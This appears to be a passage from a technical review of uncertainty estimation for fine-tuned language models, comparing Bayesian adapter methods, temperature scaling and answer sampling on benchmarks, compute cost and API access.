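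The validation questions also seem to differ from the test questions. After training on the largest set, temperature scaling raised the test NLL for all five model sizes, from 0.700 to 0.750 in the worst case. A properly fitted temperature can't raise the NLL on the questions used to fit it, because leaving T at 1 is always an option. The validation questions come from a part of Winogrande that the four training sets don't include, and they may be easier than the test questions. That would make the fitted temperature too low, so the Winogrande results probably understate how well temperature scaling can work.

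### Noisy scans

Samplawski and colleagues added random noise to the medical images in SLAKE to test whether each method's uncertainty increases as the input gets worse. The standard deviation of the noise rose in steps from 1 to 128, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B on clean images and ran each trained model ten times at every noise level.

All the methods became less accurate as the noise increased. At the highest noise level, ordinary fine-tuning still gave low entropy to its wrong answers, while BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and the Laplace approximation gave much higher entropy. Temperature scaling was competitive with them, even though its temperature was set using clean images. The results appear only as plots.

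High entropy on wrong answers is not enough to show that a method can detect them, because a method that raises entropy equally on right answers would score just as well on this test. The researchers would need to compare the entropy of right and wrong answers, for example with AUROC, which the benchmark doesn't report. SWAG had a similar problem in Dubovik and colleagues' test on unfamiliar sentences.

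### Letting the model choose what to label

In active learning, a model's uncertainty determines which examples people label next. Samplawski and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-VL-8B on SRQA:

1. Label ten examples chosen at random.
2. Train a new adapter on all the labelled examples for 1,000 steps.
3. Draw 1,000 unlabelled examples from the training set and score the model's uncertainty on each.
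4. Label the ten with the highest scores, and return to step 2.

The score was the entropy of the prediction for ordinary fine-tuning and temperature scaling. For the Bayesian methods, it was only the part of the entropy due to disagreement between draws, which should favour questions that more data could settle.

Every Bayesian method except the Laplace approximation had a better NLL than the other methods. ScalaBL did especially well, followed by deep ensembles and TFB. BLoB performed about as well as Monte Carlo dropout. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that the Laplace approximation can't estimate curvature well from so few examples.

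They present this as the clearest case for Bayesian adapters, but the method may have achieved better NLL either by choosing more useful examples or simply by being less overconfident after training on very few. A cleaner test would train the same kind of adapter on the examples each method chose and on randomly chosen examples.

Temperature scaling is a poor fit for this task because it needs labelled validation questions. SRQA's validation set has 1,000 of them, far more than the first rounds of active learning use for training.

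### Distribution shift

A temperature fitted on familiar questions stays the same for unfamiliar ones, so posterior methods should do better under distribution shift. Samplawski and colleagues trained adapters on OpenBookQA and tested them on biology, computer science, chemistry, maths and physics questions from a corrected version of MMLU. The table gives the average NLL over the five subjects, calculated from the individual results.

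| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Temperature scaling | Deep ensemble | Laplace | BLoB | ScalaBL | TFB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | 1.72 | 1.26 | 1.55 | 1.46 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.43 |
| 1.7B | 1.38 | 1.14 | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.15 | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| 4B | 1.60 | 0.81 | 1.30 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.15 |
| 8B | 1.24 | 0.77 | 1.08 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 14B | 1.25 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

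Temperature scaling had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) for the three largest models, and its lead over BLoB grew with model size. With the 8B model, the Laplace approximation had a slightly lower average ECE than temperature scaling, 11.4 percentage points against 12.6. Samplawski and colleagues consider this a weak test because the results depend heavily on what the model learned in pretraining. The shift is also mild for temperature scaling, since the questions are still multiple-choice exam questions. Jin and colleagues found that a temperature fitted on data in a completely different format could give worse results than no correction.

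A second test kept the reasoning problem the same but changed its presentation. Some questions draw a logic circuit with text characters, and others write the same logic as a formula. When the 0.6B model transferred from circuits to formulas, its accuracy fell only from 84.1% to 83.1%. From formulas to circuits, it fell from 84.8% to 62.5%.

| Trained on formulas | ECE on formulas | ECE on circuits |
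| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.1 | 12.6 |
| Temperature scaling | 3.0 | 12.3 |
| BLoB | 2.8 | 7.9 |
| TFB | 6.9 | 3.3 |

Temperature scaling didn't help because the model was already well calibrated on formulas. The best temperature for formulas was presumably close to 1, which left the confidence on circuits almost unchanged. BLoB did better, which is good evidence that a posterior can respond to a shift when a temperature doesn't. TFB's result is less convincing. It made calibration worse on formulas, probably by adding unnecessary noise, and the lower confidence then happened to suit the harder questions.

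### Bayesian-LoRA

The strongest claim for posteriors under distribution shift comes from Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*. Their method generates both adapter matrices from small random matrices. For A, it draws a 9-by-9 matrix U and computes

A = T_r · U · T_c + noise,

where T_r and T_c are learned projections that expand U to the size of A. A small invertible network reshapes the distribution of U, so it doesn't have to be Gaussian. The method learns all of this during fine-tuning and adds about 0.42 million parameters to an adapter of 4.48 million.

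Lin and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on OpenBookQA and tested it on the four distant subjects that Yang and colleagues had used for Laplace-LoRA. The table gives ECE in percentage points, with NLL in brackets. The two last-layer Laplace columns should be identical, because Lin and colleagues' temperature scaling and Laplace baselines largely match Yang and colleagues' published results.

| Subject | Temperature scaling | BLoB | Bayesian-LoRA | Last-layer Laplace, from Lin and colleagues | Last-layer Laplace, from Yang and colleagues |
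| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer science | 16.4 (1.31) | 12.6 (1.38) | 11.1 (1.22) | 30.3 (1.28) | 12.6 (1.28) |
| Engineering | 16.1 (1.32) | 22.3 (1.81) | 20.4 (1.26) | 39.7 (1.27) | 12.6 (1.27) |
| Law | 22.7 (1.65) | 25.3 (2.01) | 16.5 (1.42) | 33.6 (1.49) | 15.7 (1.49) |
| Health | 17.4 (1.36) | 16.4 (1.94) | 12.9 (1.20) | 33.5 (1.31) | 15.3 (1.31) |

The last two columns agree on NLL but not on ECE. Lin and colleagues' ECE figures probably result from a copying error. An ECE of 39.7 on engineering, where accuracy was 39%, would require an average confidence of about 79%, which is hard to reconcile with an NLL lower than that of a uniform guess (1.39).

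With Yang and colleagues' ECEs, Bayesian-LoRA has an average ECE of 15.2 over the four subjects, against 14.1 for last-layer Laplace, and the lowest ECE on two subjects rather than the three that Lin and colleagues report. It still has the lowest NLL on all four. Its NLL advantage over temperature scaling ranges from 0.06 on engineering to 0.23 on law. On law, its probabilities were still slightly worse than uniform ones.

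Because the baselines come from other training runs, some of this advantage may not come from the posterior. Lin and colleagues trained with label smoothing, which lowers the target for the correct answer from 100% to roughly 90% and so discourages extreme confidence on its own. One of their checks suggests that label smoothing was not the main cause. When they reduced the weight uncertainty almost to zero, the ECE on OpenBookQA was 9.8 and the NLL 0.70, nearly the same as for ordinary fine-tuning. The full method had an ECE of 5.7 and an NLL of 0.49, but it also raised accuracy from 77.8% to 81.6%. They did not repeat this check on the distant subjects.

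BLoB also learns its posterior during fine-tuning, yet it had a higher NLL than temperature scaling on all four subjects. Samplawski and colleagues found the same for their three largest models. So learning a posterior during training doesn't guarantee better results under distribution shift, and the gains from Bayesian-LoRA need to be tested with every method starting from the same training set-up.

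### Written answers

Samplawski and colleagues tested only questions with a fixed set of options, so their results provide little evidence about written answers. Changing the LoRA rank made little difference, and results for Google's Gemma3 were similar to those for Qwen3, but these checks used the same kinds of question.

In Lin and colleagues' tests on text, Bayesian-LoRA lowered the NLL per token on Wikipedia articles from 1.75 to 1.66. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it lowered the NLL of Qwen2.5-14B's written reasoning from 2.17 to 0.51, while temperature scaling lowered it only to 1.96. With the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, Bayesian-LoRA lowered the NLL from 1.10 to 0.72, and temperature scaling lowered it to 1.02.

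A faulty temperature baseline may explain this result. On the Wikipedia text, temperature scaling raised the validation NLL from 1.76 to 1.78. If the researchers fitted the temperature on the validation set, as is usual, the fit must have gone wrong. These measures also assess the probabilities of individual tokens, not confidence in the final answer.

Ou and colleagues' comparison of 21 methods covers written answers but includes no method that samples weights, which is the opposite gap. A test could close both gaps by drawing ten settings of an adapter's weights, generating one answer from each and grouping the answers by meaning. The natural control would be ten answers from a single setting, which take the same number of generations.

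Drawing several answers from each setting of the weights would also show where the disagreement comes from. Suppose one setting always answers "Canberra" and another always answers "Sydney". The entropy over meanings is 0.69 for the pooled answers and zero within each setting, so all the uncertainty comes from the difference between settings. If both settings instead gave each answer half the time, the pooled entropy would still be 0.69, but none of it would come from that difference. Neither version would detect a factual error stored in the frozen weights.

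### Measured latency and memory

Samplawski and colleagues measured latency and peak memory on the Winogrande test set, with four questions per batch. Ordinary fine-tuning and temperature scaling run the model once per question. BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB, dropout and ensembles run it ten times, so they were much slower, and none was significantly faster than the others. Their peak memory was almost the same as for ordinary fine-tuning, because the benchmark does the ten runs one after another.

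The Laplace approximation was slower than ordinary fine-tuning even though it needs only one set of weights. It used much more memory than any other method, and its memory use grew faster with model size. Samplawski and colleagues ran most of their experiments on 48-gigabyte GPUs but needed an 80-gigabyte one for some of the runs that used the most memory. They report latency and memory use only in plots.

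Lin and colleagues report numbers for LLaMA-2-7B on medium Winogrande, relative to ordinary fine-tuning:

| Method | Draws | Training time | Prediction time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last-layer Laplace | – | 1.05 | 1.9 |
| Full Laplace | – | 1.12 | 4.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| BLoB | 4 | 1.11 | 6.3 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 2 | 1.23 | 1.5 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 4 | 1.23 | 2.8 |

They also found that the full Laplace approximation raised peak training memory by only 0.4%. The benchmark measured memory during prediction, when the method has to compute gradients for every answer option, so the two results are consistent.

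## What each method costs and what access it needs

These timings matter only to someone who has the model's weights. Many people use a model through an interface that returns little besides text, which rules out most of the methods regardless of how long they take.

### What each method uses

In the table, "weights" means that the user can load and change the model's weights, which also gives access to token probabilities and activations. "Labelled data" means labelled questions beyond an adapter's training set. "Training data" means the adapter's training set, not the model's pretraining text. In the last column, an ordinary answer counts as 1, and the figures assume ten samples or ten draws of the weights.

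| Method | Text only | Token probabilities | Activations | Weights | Gradients | Labelled data | Training data | Set-up cost | Cost per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence | yes | – | – | – | – | – | – | none | 1 |
| Answer probability | – | yes | – | – | – | – | – | none | 1 |
| P(True) | – | yes | – | – | – | – | – | none | 1.1 to 2 |
| Temperature scaling | for stated confidence | for option probabilities | – | – | – | yes | – | one run over the labelled questions | 1 |
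| Sampling and grouping answers | yes | – | – | – | – | – | – | none | 5 to 10 |
| Correctness probe | – | – | yes | – | – | yes | – | one answer per labelled question | 1 |
| Semantic entropy probe | – | – | yes | – | – | – | – | several answers per training question | 1 |
| GAPA | – | – | yes | yes | – | – | inputs | one run over the reference text | 1, plus the variance calculation |
| TFB | – | – | – | yes | – | – | inputs | up to five rounds of noisy runs | 10 |
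| Last-layer Laplace | – | – | yes | yes | last layer | – | inputs | one pass for the curvature | 1 to 2 |
| Full Laplace | – | – | – | yes | yes | – | inputs | one pass with gradients | about 5 for four options |
| Monte Carlo dropout | – | – | – | yes | in training | – | yes | training with dropout | 10 |
| SWAG | – | – | – | yes | in training | – | yes | extra training | 10 |
| BLoB, ScalaBL | – | – | – | yes | in training | – | yes | one fine-tuning run | 10 |
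| Deep ensemble | – | – | – | yes, or a fine-tuning service | in training | – | yes | ten fine-tuning runs | 10 |

Ou and colleagues classify semantic entropy as needing access to the model's internals, but only the version that weights answers by their probabilities needs it. They also rate the computation required by both Deg and TFB as "medium", although Deg can reuse some work across samples and TFB has to repeat it.

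### The cost of one question

A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 8 trillion operations to read a 300-token question and write a 200-token answer, a total of 500 tokens. The number of tokens is a fair measure of computation for short texts, but the attention layers add noticeably more for long ones.

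The model can process the question once, store its activations, and start all ten sampled answers from them. With a 300-token question and 200-token answers, the total is 300 + 10 · 200 = 2,300 tokens.

Grouping the answers by meaning then takes up to 10 · 9 = 90 entailment checks, counting both directions. If each check covers two 200-token answers, the entailment model processes 36,000 tokens. It has 0.4 billion parameters, a twentieth as many as the language model, so this takes as much compute as running the language model over 1,800 tokens. The checks therefore nearly double the total, to the equivalent of 4,100 tokens.

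Phillips and colleagues say semantic entropy needs S sampled answers plus S² checks to compare them, so doubling the number of answers roughly quadruples the number of checks. Other ways of grouping the answers take less computation. Comparing each new answer with only one member of each existing group takes 18 checks when all ten answers agree, and an embedding model needs ten runs for ten answers.

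Ten draws of the weights can't share one pass over the question, because different weights produce different activations. Each draw has to process the question again, so all ten take 10 · (300 + 200) = 5,000 tokens. If only the last layer is noisy, as in the TFB timings, the draws can share the computation in the earlier layers.

The table also shows the totals for a reasoning model that writes 5,000 tokens before its 200-token answer. Multiples of a single answer are in brackets.

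| | Direct answer | With 5,000 tokens of reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One answer | 500 (1.0) | 5,500 (1.0) |
| Ten sampled answers | 2,300 (4.6) | 52,300 (9.5) |
| Ten sampled answers and 90 checks | 4,100 (8.2) | 54,100 (9.8) |
| Ten weight samples | 5,000 (10.0) | 55,000 (10.0) |
| Ten weight samples and 90 checks | 6,800 (13.6) | 56,800 (10.3) |

With a reasoning model, sampling answers takes almost as much compute as sampling weights. Processing the question once for all the answers saves about 5%, and the checks add about 3% because they compare only the final answers.

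Papers often count runs instead of tokens, which changes how much compute a method appears to need. Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, count semantic entropy with ten samples as 11 times the compute of one answer, because they generate the answer at a sampling temperature of 0.1 and then draw ten more at 1.0. They count P(True) as twice the compute because it takes a second run. But if the second prompt continues the same conversation, the model only has to process the new tokens, so a 30-token prompt would add 6%.

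Waiting time can grow less than computation because a GPU spends much of its time on each new token loading the weights, and one load can be used for all ten sampled answers. Draws of a LoRA adapter share the frozen weights, so a system could in principle run them in parallel too, although the benchmark by Samplawski and colleagues ran them one after another.

Customers of closed models pay by the token, and output costs more than input. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. One answer in the example would cost about 1 cent without reasoning. But the model's reasoning is always on, and 5,000 reasoning tokens would raise the cost to 21 cents for one answer and $2.10 for ten.

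Reusing the stored question saves little here. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for input stored from an earlier request, but that input must be at least 512 tokens long, so a 300-token question is too short. Even without that limit, the discount on nine repeated questions would save about 2 cents.

Small models are far cheaper. At the GPT-6 Luna prices in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), ten answers generated without reasoning cost about a tenth of a cent.

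### What closed models return

Developers now get less access to the strongest closed models than they did to older ones. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, they can set a sampling temperature or request token probabilities only when reasoning effort is "none", and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none". The release notes for GPT-6.2 (November 2026) list no change to these limits.

| Model | Token probabilities | Sampling temperature |
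| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | no | fixed |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | only with reasoning off | adjustable only with reasoning off |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | no option listed | fixed |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | no, according to a user | ignored |

Google's support for token probabilities has changed within about a year. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced them for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. Developers in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* later reported that requests for token probabilities had suddenly started to fail on preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, found that token probabilities were missing from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash but still worked in the older 2.5 Flash.

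The lack of access to logprobs is at least partly deliberate. When LossFunctionary asked about their absence from Google's newer interface, in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, the reply was that it was "working as intended".

The sampling temperature is also disappearing from Gemini. Vincent Schmalbach's *Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite Ignore Temperature*, citing Google's migration guide, reports that these two models accept the setting but ignore it. A developer could therefore compare answers at 0.1 and 1.0, see no difference, and wrongly conclude that the model is certain. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* still describes the setting, with an example for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and warns that the available parameters may differ between models. The safest course with any later Gemini model is to test whether changing the temperature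 has an effect.

Under these limits, a developer using GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 can still use stated confidence and agreement between sampled answers, and can rescale both with labelled questions. Conformal prediction also works if each answer's score is its share of the samples. A developer can approximate P(True) by asking the model several times whether an answer is true and counting the "true" verdicts, but each verdict requires another run.

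GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna provide token probabilities, but only with reasoning off. A calibration temperature fitted to these probabilities may be wrong for the same model with reasoning on. A developer could also have GPT-6 Luna judge whether an answer from GPT-6 Astra is true and use the probability Luna gives to "true". This is cheap, but it measures Luna's confidence, which is likely to be least useful on questions that are too hard for Luna.

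No closed model in the table supports probes, GAPA, the Laplace approximation, SWAG, TFB or dropout, because its weights and activations stay on the provider's servers. Fine-tuning through a provider doesn't solve this, because the customer usually gets a new model name to use in requests, not a file of weights. The latest fine-tuning entry in OpenAI's changelog, from June 2025, concerns the GPT-4.1 family and doesn't mention downloads.

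Deep ensembles are a partial exception. A customer could pay for several fine-tuning runs and average the resulting models' answers without seeing their weights, but only if the provider still offers fine-tuning for the base model.

Every method in the first table can be used with a downloaded model such as Qwen3. The pretraining data are usually unavailable, but this matters little for methods that treat only an adapter's weights as uncertain, since the user has the adapter's training set.

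### Multiple choice and long answers

Some methods also suit only certain kinds of answer. Linearised Laplace gives a distribution over one set of logits. For a four-option question, that set covers the whole answer, and the method needs only four gradients. Sampling answers to such a question is pointless if the option probabilities are available and the model doesn't reason first, because the sample frequencies would only approximate those probabilities.

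A 200-token answer has 200 sets of logits, and each depends on the tokens before it. One gradient can still give the variance of a particular answer's log-probability, but it doesn't show which other answers were likely. Finding those requires generating whole answers from sampled weights, with the weights held fixed throughout each answer.

Averaging the settings' probabilities at every token looks simpler, because it produces a single text. But a plain average goes wrong once the settings disagree. Suppose setting A starts its answer with "Sydney" 1% of the time and setting B 99% of the time. Once the text starts with "Sydney", Bayes' rule gives B 99% of the weight. If the probability that the founding date comes next as "1788" is 10% under A and 90% under B, the correct average is

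0.01 · 0.10 + 0.99 · 0.90 = 0.89,

while a plain average gives 0.50.

Length also affects which of the methods that need no training works best. Seifi and colleagues compared these methods on twelve open models that answer questions about images and have between 2 and 72 billion parameters. The table gives the average AUROC. Kernel language entropy is a version of semantic entropy that uses degrees of similarity instead of fixed groups.

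| Method | Cost | Short answers | Full sentences | Long answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest token entropy, at a sampling temperature of 0.1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Highest token entropy, at 1.0 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| P(True) | 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 11 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Kernel language entropy, ten samples | 11 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

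On short answers, token entropy at a sampling temperature of 1.0 nearly matched the best method with much less computation. Drawing ten samples adds little on multiple-choice questions, where the samples formed only 1.4 to 2.3 groups on average. On long answers, kernel language entropy had the highest average score, but P(True) scored higher in the largest models (0.76 versus 0.72).

Computing the entropy at temperature 1.0 takes two generations instead of one. As Seifi and colleagues point out, one different token changes all the later probabilities, so rescaling the stored logits of the first answer can't reproduce this entropy. A one-letter answer has no later tokens, so rescaling should be enough.

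They also tried choosing the method by answer length, with token entropy for short answers and P(True) for longer ones. This matched kernel language entropy's overall AUROC of 0.74 and used 2 units of compute instead of 11. However, it withheld many correct answers. At an error rate of at most 20%, it could answer 48% of the questions. The models were right on 61% overall, so a perfect ranking would have let it answer up to about 76% at that error rate.

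The result is of little use for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, because token entropy and P(True) both need token probabilities. With those models, a developer who wants more than the model's stated confidence has to pay for repeated samples.

### Quantised models

People who run models on their own computers often use quantised versions, which store each weight in fewer bits. An 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Rounding the weights changes the logits, so a user should fit the calibration temperature on the quantised model, not on the original.

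Posterior methods can still work on a quantised model if they treat only the adapter's weights as uncertain. The frozen weights stay at 4 bits and the adapter at 16, and gradients for the adapter can pass through the frozen layers. The Laplace approximation, SWAG and TFB can work on the adapter as before, but they need to measure curvature or noise tolerance with the quantised weights in place.

Merging each noisy adapter into the 4-bit weights would distort the noise, because each merged weight has to be rounded to one of 16 levels. Suppose the levels are 0.01 apart. A weight that sits on one level has to move by more than 0.005 to round to the next. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 would almost never move it that far, so nearly all the draws would be identical. With a standard deviation of 0.005, about a third of such weights would jump by 0.01 or more, and the rest would not change.

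### When the model changes

A calibration temperature is valid for one set of weights, one kind of prompt and one reasoning setting. A downloaded model stays the same until its user replaces it, but a provider can change a hosted model without changing its name. For example, OpenAI regularly updates "chat-latest", which points to the newest ChatGPT model, and did so on October 7 and November 24, 2026.

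A fitted temperature can become outdated even if the model's name stays the same. In September 2026, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and recommended that developers who use images rerun their evaluations. A temperature fitted on image questions before the fix may now be wrong. By contrast, when OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster in February 2026, it left the weights unchanged, so there was no obvious reason to refit.

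Customers can also cause such a change themselves. Anthropic sets the default reasoning effort to high for Claude Fable 5.2 and medium for Claude Opus 5.5, so someone who replaces only the model name in a request also changes the effort.

Refitting is easy but not always cheap. At the 21 cents per answer calculated above, running 500 labelled questions through Claude Fable 5.2 costs about $105. If the confidence comes from ten samples per question, it costs about $1,050. Using fewer questions to check for a change saves money but detects only large shifts. With 200 questions and 80% accuracy, for example, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points.

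If the base model's weights change, the user has to train a new adapter and fit the posterior again, because the curvature, the snapshots and the amount of noise all describe an adapter for the old weights. Semantic entropy has no fitted part, so it keeps working, but the user has to recheck any threshold for rejecting answers.

### Combining methods

A user can average a prediction over several settings of the weights, then rescale it with a temperature. The posterior adjusts confidence differently for each question, and the temperature corrects the remaining overall error. This especially suits TFB, because its search doesn't measure how overconfident the model is.

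The user should fit the temperature last, on the averaged predictions. Suppose two draws of the weights give "yes" a lead of 4 and 1 in the logits. Their probabilities are 0.98 and 0.73, which average 0.86. Dividing the logit of that average by a temperature of 2 gives 0.71, but dividing each lead by 2 before averaging gives 0.75. A temperature fitted to a single setting of the weights would tend to overcorrect, because averaging lowers confidence again. Combining temperature scaling with averaging requires labelled questions, so it loses one advantage of TFB and the Laplace approximation.

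The same idea works for closed models, using agreement between samples instead of a posterior. With ten sampled answers, the largest group of matching answers has a share between 0.1 and 1.0, in steps of 0.1. Isotonic regression can map each share to the accuracy observed on labelled questions. If unanimous answers are right 85% of the time, they get a confidence of 85%. This corrects for repeated errors only on average.

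Another combination reduces token use by sampling only when a score that takes little compute is low. In the example with direct answers, nine more samples and the checks add 3,600 tokens to the first 500. If a system does this for the least certain 20% of questions, the average is 500 + 0.2 · 3,600 = 1,220 tokens per question, or 2.4 times the tokens for one answer, compared with 8.2 times if it samples on every question. The system would not sample on questions it got wrong with high confidence, but sampling would miss many of those mistakes anyway.
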